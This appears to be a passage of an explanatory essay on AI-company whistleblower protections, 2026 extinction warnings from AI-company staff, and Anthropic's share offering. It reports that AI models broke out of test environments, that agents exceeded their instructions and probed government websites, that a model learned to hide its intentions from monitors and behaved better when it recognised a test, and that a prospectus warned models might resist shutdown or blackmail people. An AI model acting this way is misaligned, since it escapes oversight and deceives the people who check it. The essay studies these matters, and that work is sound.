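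### The letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, as did two who had left. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the limits of their systems and safeguards that they don't have to share. Employees could tell the public, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower law is little help because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signers broke no law. They asked companies to do four things:

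1. Stop using agreements that ban criticism over risks, and stop threatening the equity of people who criticise.
2. Create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

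The signers were broadly right about the law. Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a rule, but private employees are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues say most state laws have the same limit, with New York an exception. Congress has often addressed this gap one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists a 1978 law for nuclear workers and a 2000 law for airline staff.

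The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would in practice judge whether the other processes had failed. But none of the requests would give staff a vote on whether to release a model. The signers wanted to be heard, which is a claim only to epistemic authority. That claim is stronger for faulty safeguards than for human extinction, which the letter also mentions.

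### What California protects

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and gives its strongest protections to employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Amendments to the bill removed contractors, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

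These employees may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, but only if it results from a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. A fault that injured hundreds of people in separate incidents would not count. Employees may also report that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules.

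For either kind of report, the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. The report can go to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or the public.

A company may not punish an employee for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. If it does, the employee can sue and ask the court to stop the retaliation while the case continues. In a dismissal case, for example, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A company that loses may have to pay the employee's legal fees.

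Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their officers and directors every quarter. The objection that engineers raised the night before the Challenger launch never reached the officials in charge. Senior people could have learned about the damaged seals months earlier from quarterly reports, though these would have been far too slow to relay that objection.

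### A faulty test three days before release

Suppose a safety researcher at a large Californian developer is checking the results of a test three days before a new model's planned release. The test measures whether the model will help people make biological weapons. Testers gave it 200 dangerous requests and recorded 196 refusals, or 98 per cent. The researcher discovers that 60 of the recorded refusals were blank answers caused by a software fault. The model definitely refused only 136 requests, so its true refusal rate could be anywhere from 68 to 98 per cent.

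She knows that the test is unreliable, but she doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. She probably has reasonable cause to report a danger if earlier versions gave expert help with weapons, but she may not if every earlier test found the model harmless.

She might instead report a breach of the transparency rules. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases the model, and it may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but that defence would be weak if the company published the 98 per cent figure after she had explained the fault. However, SB 53 protects reports that a company "has violated" the rules, and three days before release the company may not have published anything. It could already be in breach if it had promised in its published safety plan to check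 its tests first, since large developers must follow their own plans. Otherwise, she is clearly protected only after the release, when her warning is less useful.

| Disclosure | Does SB 53 protect it? |
| --- | --- |
| She tells her manager or the Attorney General that the fault may hide a serious weapons risk | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe it |
| After the release, she tells the Attorney General that the company knowingly published a misleading figure | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe it |
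| She reports only that somebody wrote the test badly | Probably not |
| She tells a journalist | No |
| A marketing employee tells the Attorney General about the misleading figure | Not under the new protections, but an older state law covers reports of violations |
| A contractor who ran the test tells the Attorney General | No |

SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue for up to $1 million per violation but gives no power to keep a model off the market, so even a protected report would not delay the release.

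### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*, it will require large developers to publish their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents, and the state's Attorney General will be able to sue those that don't. Because violations will be illegal, staff will be able to report them under ordinary whistleblower law. The Attorney General, Letitia James, has already asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, which they may do anonymously (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

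The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if the authorities don't act in time, or if there is good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. The researcher could therefore sometimes go to a journalist, but only to report a breach of the law.

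The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, proposed in the US Senate in 2025, would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide, whatever their job. It would protect them when they report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The protection would apply to reports made to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or a member of Congress, but not to the press. An employee who won a retaliation case would get their job back, twice the lost pay, and damages. No contract could waive these rights.

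The researcher would not have to believe that more than 50 people might be hurt. But with three days left, her company could say that it was still responding to the fault. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" would let employers defend themselves by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. They also note that the bill leaves out people at independent organisations that test a developer's models, and does not explicitly cover equity. For someone in Kokotajlo's position, the shares might be worth more than double pay.

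The bill is not yet law. In June 2026 senators proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September its sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Staff at publicly traded companies may already have some protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they report securities fraud or a breach of the securities regulator's rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Reporting that a company misled investors about safety might qualify, but reporting only that its model is dangerous would not.

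### Federal attempts to override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, but so far Congress has passed no law that does. The main attempts have instead been an executive order of December 2025, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration has had some success in stopping new state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

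The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It does not list whistleblower protection, but if California's transparency rules lost their force, AI employees there would no longer be protected when reporting breaches of them. They would keep only the narrow protection for reporting catastrophic dangers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Lori Trahan, expected the bill to replace state frontier safety laws. She has since been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

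### Secrets, leaks and false alarms

Companies have legitimate secrets, and a report on a faulty safety test might show rivals how a company trains its models or show attackers how to get past its safeguards. This is a strong argument against publishing everything, but a much weaker one against telling a regulator. California exempts employees' reports from its public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before sharing them. But buyers, insurers and investors learn nothing from a confidential report unless officials act on it, so markets still don't price the risk.

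An employee may also leak selectively, or see only part of the evidence. A researcher might not know, for example, that another team had repeated a test with working software. A regulator can ask the company for the other results, but a newspaper reader can't. Companies also choose what to publish, so an outsider who hears only from the company is relying on a selective account too.

Some employees will also mistake a disagreement over acceptable risk for a danger. Two researchers can agree that a model refuses 90 per cent of dangerous requests but disagree about whether that is good enough to release it, and a reasonable-belief standard will sometimes protect the one who is wrong.

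How reliable reports need to be depends on what officials do with them. Suppose an investigation costs $2 million, and acting on a correct report prevents a $1 billion loss, roughly the smallest property loss that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. Investigating every report is worthwhile if more than 1 in 500 is correct. If officials also stopped the release while they investigated, and each case then cost $50 million in total, more than 1 in 20 would have to be correct. It therefore makes sense to protect many reports that would not justify stopping a release.

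### Who has used the channels

Nobody outside the government can yet tell how often employees have made reports under SB 53, because the Attorney General's anonymized annual summaries don't begin until January 2027.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her concerns were unrelated. She denies the discrimination. SB 53's rules on proof would help someone in her position only if the law protected the original complaint, and most child-safety problems fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

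One known use of a formal channel comes from Britain. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in October 2026, had signed an agreement that barred him from ever criticising the company. British law voids such a term to the extent that it blocks a legally protected disclosure, but staff may not know that or may not want to test it in court. Kirsch said he challenged the clause through a formal protected disclosure in September and nothing changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. On 21 October he posted the clause online, and an engineer who was also leaving described hers to the BBC. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who left. By 3 November Google had dropped the lifetime ban for new hires but had not changed existing contracts.

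## Extinction warnings from AI company staff in 2026

Employees who reveal no secrets and haven't agreed to stay silent can warn the public without relying on whistleblower law. In 2026 more than a thousand people at AI companies signed a letter about the speed of AI development, and several said that AI might kill everyone. They had much more evidence for their claims about how AI systems behave now, which they study every day, than for their predictions about what will happen to the world.

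### From the July letter to Amodei's essays

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Late that month, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon do AI research by itself and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

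The letter's signatories asked only for the means to slow AI development later, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported the letter as a call to slow development. The letter gave no probability of disaster, and people with very different fears could sign it.

OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks that summer. It resumed under tighter controls but held back the largest training run it had ever planned, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). It paused training again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It resumed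 training on 1 October.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two people who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

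Four days later Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then coordinating the pace among democratic countries, and then worldwide. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him (Singh, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, 2026). President Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes". Soon afterwards the safety researchers Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels announced that they had left Google DeepMind, and other staff gave testimony on frominside.ai.

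### What the staff know about alignment

Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Marks wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align even today's systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both men are well placed to make these mechanism claims, because they test alignment methods for a living and often find out within days whether one has worked. The head of Anthropic's alignment research would know if the company had a reliable method, though he can't know that nobody will ever find one.

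Outsiders can check much of this. In 2025 Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the independent safety laboratory Apollo Research, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow rules against deception, then tested it in situations designed to elicit violations. The share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. That is a large improvement, but at that rate the model would still act covertly 4,000 times in a million such situations. After training, the model's reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and it acted covertly less often when its reasoning mentioned this. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory.

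In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The researchers asked the models directly, so the result doesn't show how often a model notices a test unprompted.

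The arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of real tasks, recognises a share r of tests, and always behaves well in a test it recognises. Testers will measure a rate of

b × (1 − r)

If the model misbehaves 2 per cent of the time but behaves well in the 80 per cent of tests it recognises, testers will see it misbehave 0.4 per cent of the time, a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct this.

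Reading the model's reasoning might help, but OpenAI found in 2025 that a model can learn to hide its intentions in that reasoning if it knows someone is monitoring it, according to AFP.

By 2026, evidence also came from outside the companies. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test and had behaved in ways that may have been deceptive (Liu 2026, *Slamming on the brakes*, Yicai). The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI did not confirm this, and the department found no sign that its site had been affected.

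Human error contributed to some of the incidents, since Anthropic's testers had mistakenly left their models connected to the internet. But an internet connection would not have led a model to attack strangers if it had no inclination to do so. The claim that nobody can yet reliably align these systems has held up well, and outsiders should be able to check it better in future. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators who have the same kind of access as its employees.

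Little of this evidence bears directly on extinction. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* includes Hubinger's caveat that the risk from present models is low. He is worried about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. He has to extrapolate to that from today's models, as the statisticians did when they estimated the risk of a shuttle launch 22 degrees colder than any before it, but unlike him, they knew which part would fail.

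### What the percentages refer to

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* report several estimates that people often quote side by side.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | the same, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
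| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Elon Musk, xAI | up to 20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" |

These five statements are not directly comparable. Amodei's phrase could cover disasters that most people survive. Only the first two have a deadline, although Hinton had earlier suggested 10 per cent over 20 years as a reasonable figure to give governments. Free Press Journal attaches the condition about regulation to Hubinger's estimate too, but his post does not include it. Engels gave no figure and called the chance of serious harm within five years real but hard to quantify (Free Press Journal).

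The condition can matter more than the number. Suppose two researchers agree that the risk is 20 per cent if companies race and 4 per cent if they coordinate. One thinks coordination is 75 per cent likely, and reports an overall risk of

0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20% = 8%

Suppose two AI company employees both put the risk of extinction at 20 per cent without coordination and 4 per cent with it. One thinks coordination is 75 per cent likely and reports an overall risk of 8 per cent. The other thinks it is 25 per cent likely and reports 16 per cent. The second estimate is twice the first, but the two employees disagree only about politics, where neither has special knowledge. A government deciding whether to push for coordination needs to know how much it would reduce the risk, which cannot be worked out from either overall figure.

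In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build and govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks the right choices could make it very small. He also opposes a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

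Narayanan and Kapoor, who also opposed licensing AI developers, argue that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. A car insurer looks at past accidents among similar drivers, who form what forecasters call a reference class. Forecasters have suggested several reference classes for extinction by AI, including the industrial revolution and the extinction of animals. But none of them shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or to lose control of it.

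Another way is to calculate from an accepted theory. Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, although none ever has. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

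A forecaster with neither can still ask for trust because of a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record on elections shows little about skill at predicting extinction. They also argue that exaggerating small risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who always give the true probability, except that one never goes below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing which forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

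Those enormous numbers depend on the set-up. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1 per cent, so the two forecasters nearly always agree. Suppose that someone instead tested the second forecaster only on independent events with a true probability of one in a million. The forecaster would say 1 per cent each time. After 300 such questions, the chance of seeing no events at all if the forecaster were right would be

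0.99^300 = 0.049

or about 5 per cent. So a few hundred questions would be enough to expose someone who habitually exaggerates rare risks. But the questions would have to resemble AI extinction closely enough for the result to carry over, which brings back the missing reference class. On extinction itself, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection stands.

They also make an argument about legitimacy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons and should not act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. David Estlund set a similar condition for anyone who claims a right to rule because of expertise.

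### Acting without a reliable number

The blogger Scott Alexander has defended putting probabilities on unique events. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him, and object to the AI extinction estimates only for their lack of evidence.

A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two authors can't be confident in their own view that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably make extinction more likely. They reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction. Robert Kehoe's rule gave the makers of leaded petrol the same advantage, but it made sense only if harm would show up early enough to correct, which extinction would not. Yandell Henderson's opposite rule put the burden on the makers, but anyone who had to prove that a new technology could never kill everyone might never be allowed to build anything.

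The number matters more for some policies than for others. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the extinction risk, and each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million.

| Extinction risk without the measure | Value of removing a tenth of it |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | $80 trillion |
| 0.38% | $3 trillion |
| 1 in a million | $800 million |

Putting evaluators inside a few companies would be worthwhile on the figures in either of the first two rows, and perhaps the third, so someone can favour it without deciding whether Hubinger is right. Stopping AI development might cost many trillions of dollars in lost medicine and growth, so whether it is worthwhile depends on which row one accepts. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation because the stakes are so large that even an invented probability can justify drastic action. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is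 negligible. Their reader asked whether policies should also have to work if the risk is high.

### What the surveys asked

One researcher's estimate might be eccentric, so people often cite surveys. The best known come from the research organisation AI Impacts. The Forecasting Research Institute instead ran a tournament in 2022, in which 169 people spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. Some were experts on AI or other dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues did not ask for a probability in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026).

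| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 machine learning researchers | Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | The same survey | Chance that losing control of advanced AI causes this | Median 10% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
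| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | The same | Median 0.38% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |

The two AI Impacts medians cannot both be right. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, but the more vivid wording probably also raised the answers. If a few words can double an estimate, it has little solid knowledge behind it. AI Impacts' larger 2023 survey, which Andrew Leigh cited, found the same two medians, which shows that the result is repeatable but doesn't make it any better founded.

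The AI Impacts question also counts permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, while the tournament's question covered only extinction by a set date. A quarter of the AI experts in the tournament put the probability at 12 per cent or above, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or below. Few participants changed their minds over months of argument.

In June and July 2024, a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues invited responses from about 99,500 researchers who had published AI papers. Of those who answered, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The most common main worry was malicious use, which 11 per cent named, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that public debate exaggerates how much the field worries about extinction. This seems right about people's main worries,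 but a person can put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

Fewer than 8 per cent of the people invited to the survey took part, and 77 per cent of the sample worked in universities or research organisations. The survey took place two years before the warnings of 2026. It therefore shows little about what people building the most advanced models think now. But respondents who worked in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI.

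### Who has predicted AI well

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but the 2022 tournament also included questions about the next few years. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked those answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI models reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

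Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if people trusted any of the extinction estimates, they should trust the superforecasters'. The institute's check weakens that advice, because people who underestimate how fast AI improves may also underestimate how soon it becomes dangerous. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction was about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. But across all the subjects the institute could check, the experts were not clearly more accurate than the superforecasters, and people who worried more about extinction had predicted the near future no better or worse than the others. The record supports giving AI experts more weight on how fast capabilities will grow, but does not show whose extinction estimate is better.

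People can badly misjudge an outcome even when they watch it happen. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with it. They used AI for hours every day but never saw how long the same task would have taken without it.

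The slowdown measured in the first trial is out of date. In February 2026 METR reported new results in which developers from that trial were about 18 per cent faster with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The first trial still shows that developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work, so their confidence about its effect on civilisation should not count for much by itself.

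Shorter-term predictions could give the staff the feedback they lack. In September 2026 Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers could measure much of that ability on isolated networks without waiting for an attack, and by September 2027 it should be clear whether he was roughly right. A series of such predictions would begin to establish a track record, though not one on extinction.

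### Fear as marketing

Hubinger's post came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took it for either a blunder or what Axios calls fear marketing. OpenAI's pauses attracted similar suspicion. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company paused for safety or because training went badly, and Liu quotes people who wondered whether companies would start using safety to explain away bad training runs.

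In 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely tested the general charge that talk of extinction helps to sell AI. For *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, he looked up what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. If the charge were true, most of them should have been warning of it too. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Sam Altman had talked about extinction more freely before OpenAI had much to sell.

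A reader answered that companies have different things to sell. A company that keeps its models secret benefits if people think powerful models are too dangerous to share, while one that relies on open models benefits if people think the danger is exaggerated. This fair point applies to reassurances as much as to warnings.

Giving up a lot to issue a warning shows only that the speaker is sincere. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, though he said the money barely affected his decision. Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI to join METR, a nonprofit. Anthropic, by contrast, might lose very little in a coordinated slowdown, because every rival would have to slow down too. Amodei argued that coordination would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic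 and OpenAI already dominate the most advanced work, and a rule that slows everyone tends to protect whoever is ahead. Amodei's promise to admit evaluators is better evidence of his sincerity, because he made it before any rival did.

Hubinger's admission that there was no plan for aligning superintelligence is also odd as advertising, because customers could infer from it that the product is powerful but also that its makers may not be able to control the next one.

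### Who chooses to work there

Even sincere staff are an unusual sample. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people go into AI research because they think AI will change the world, and then work among others who think the same. People who believe this can easily come to think that AI might destroy the world. Hubinger's job is to find ways Anthropic's alignment methods could fail, and he has been a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction for many years. His concern may have led him to the job, so holding the job is not enough evidence that his concern is justified.

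Selection works in the other direction too. People who think building advanced AI is reckless often refuse to do it, or resign as Coxon did, while optimists stay. Suppose half of all AI researchers put the risk at 1 per cent and half at 20 per cent, for an average of 10.5 per cent. If the worried half are three times as likely to take safety jobs, the average on safety teams will be about 15 per cent. If the optimists are three times as likely to take jobs building the models, the average there will be about 6 per cent. The teams would differ this much even if nobody had learned anything about the risk at work.

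If senior staff worry more, as Marks remarked, it could be because they have seen more evidence. But AI companies were small when their senior staff joined, and some, including Anthropic, attracted people who were already worried. To separate these explanations, somebody would have to ask employees what they think when they arrive and again later. The July letter isn't enough to separate them, because it doesn't show what share of each company's staff declined to sign.

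This objection applies less to people who have changed their minds. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio said in 2018 that scenarios of runaway superintelligence were not realistic. By 2023 he was calling for a pause in training the largest models, according to AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*. He entered the field in the 1980s, before he had these fears, so they can't be why he entered it. He also argued that when experts disagree about whether something is dangerous, people should protect themselves.

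### Builders who disagree

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Hinton. He has seen the same progress but has not become afraid. In 2018 he said "we should not worry about" robots wanting to take over the world, arguing that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. In 2019 he expected mistakes, as with the early jet airliners that lost their wings, but did not expect AI to threaten human existence by accident. By 2023 he thought people had greatly exaggerated the alignment problem and underestimated their ability to solve it.

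LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, and Meta gave away its models, so he had an interest in reassuring people. But his arguments still deserve an answer on their merits. Hinton's answer to the first is that a capable AI might seek control without desiring power for its own sake, because more control would help it achieve almost any goal its makers gave it. This is partly a claim about mechanism, which experiments can test on today's models.

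The comparison with airliners is harder to settle. Engineers made flying safe by studying crashes, and the AI incidents of 2026 fit that pattern quite well, because the models did limited damage and the companies paused and improved their controls. Hubinger and Coxon would reply that learning from mistakes works only while people survive them and stay in charge, and that a superintelligent system might not allow a second attempt. LeCun has no better record than they do at predicting whether AI will reach that point suddenly or after many smaller warnings.

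*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum post from 2023, asks how much anyone should change their mind because Hinton is worried or LeCun is not. It credits the three pioneers it discusses for backing neural networks when most of the field did not. But they had done little work on the newest models, and like almost everyone else, they failed to foresee how fast AI would improve. The post concludes that their opinions should carry more weight than most people's, but much less than a physicist's opinion on the power of an atomic bomb would have carried.

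## Anthropic's share offering and what prices can show

In November 2026 investors had to price Anthropic, one of the companies whose staff were warning of extinction. They bought more than $100 billion of its shares, even though it had described the dangers to them in a legal document. This does not necessarily mean that they disbelieved the warnings.

### What the prospectus told investors

A prospectus is the document a US company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, and 93 of the 335 pages were about risk. The prospectus for SpaceX, which went public in June, had 38 pages on risk out of more than 250 (AP, in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that advanced AI without enough safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".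 CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes more specific warnings, including that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to keep running. Anthropic's own models now help to develop their successors, and the company admitted that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and make safe.

In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers would word a risk like ending civilisation. The lawyers wrote a conditional sentence that gave no probability. Shareholders who lose money can sue if the company left out a serious risk, and adding one more risk to a list of hundreds has almost no downside. The sentence is therefore weak evidence of how large Anthropic thinks the risk is. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade gives investors a much better idea of how worried some of the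 staff are.

Anthropic also had a reason to sound calm, because it was selling shares. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the filing on thezvi and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. He thought the company was playing down the danger "quite a lot". The risk factors in such a filing are also meant to warn buyers about threats to their investment. When Anthropic wrote that AI might progress faster than it could test new models, it went on to describe harm to its own business. The deaths of people who own no shares matter in such a document only if they lead to lawsuits, new rules or lost customers.

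Investors who took the warnings seriously could do little except not buy. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's main plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company told investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. The founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so the new shareholders cannot outvote them to slow the company down.

### The offering and the weeks after it

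Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. Together with private sales to companies such as Google and Microsoft, the offering raised more than $107 billion, the most in history, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

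The shares then fell below $83 on 24 November and touched $73.85 the next day, before reaching a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. They closed that day at $121.04, for a market value of $1.62 trillion (finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026)). That value is lower than the first day's figure because it excludes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the first day's value at $1.3 trillion without those shares and $1.8 trillion with them.

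The Paypers also reports that in early October, before the sale, would-be buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They cut this to about $1.4 or $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and cut it again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. These are ordinary reasons to revise a valuation, and they are unrelated to the risk of extinction.

### Why a high price does not refute the warnings

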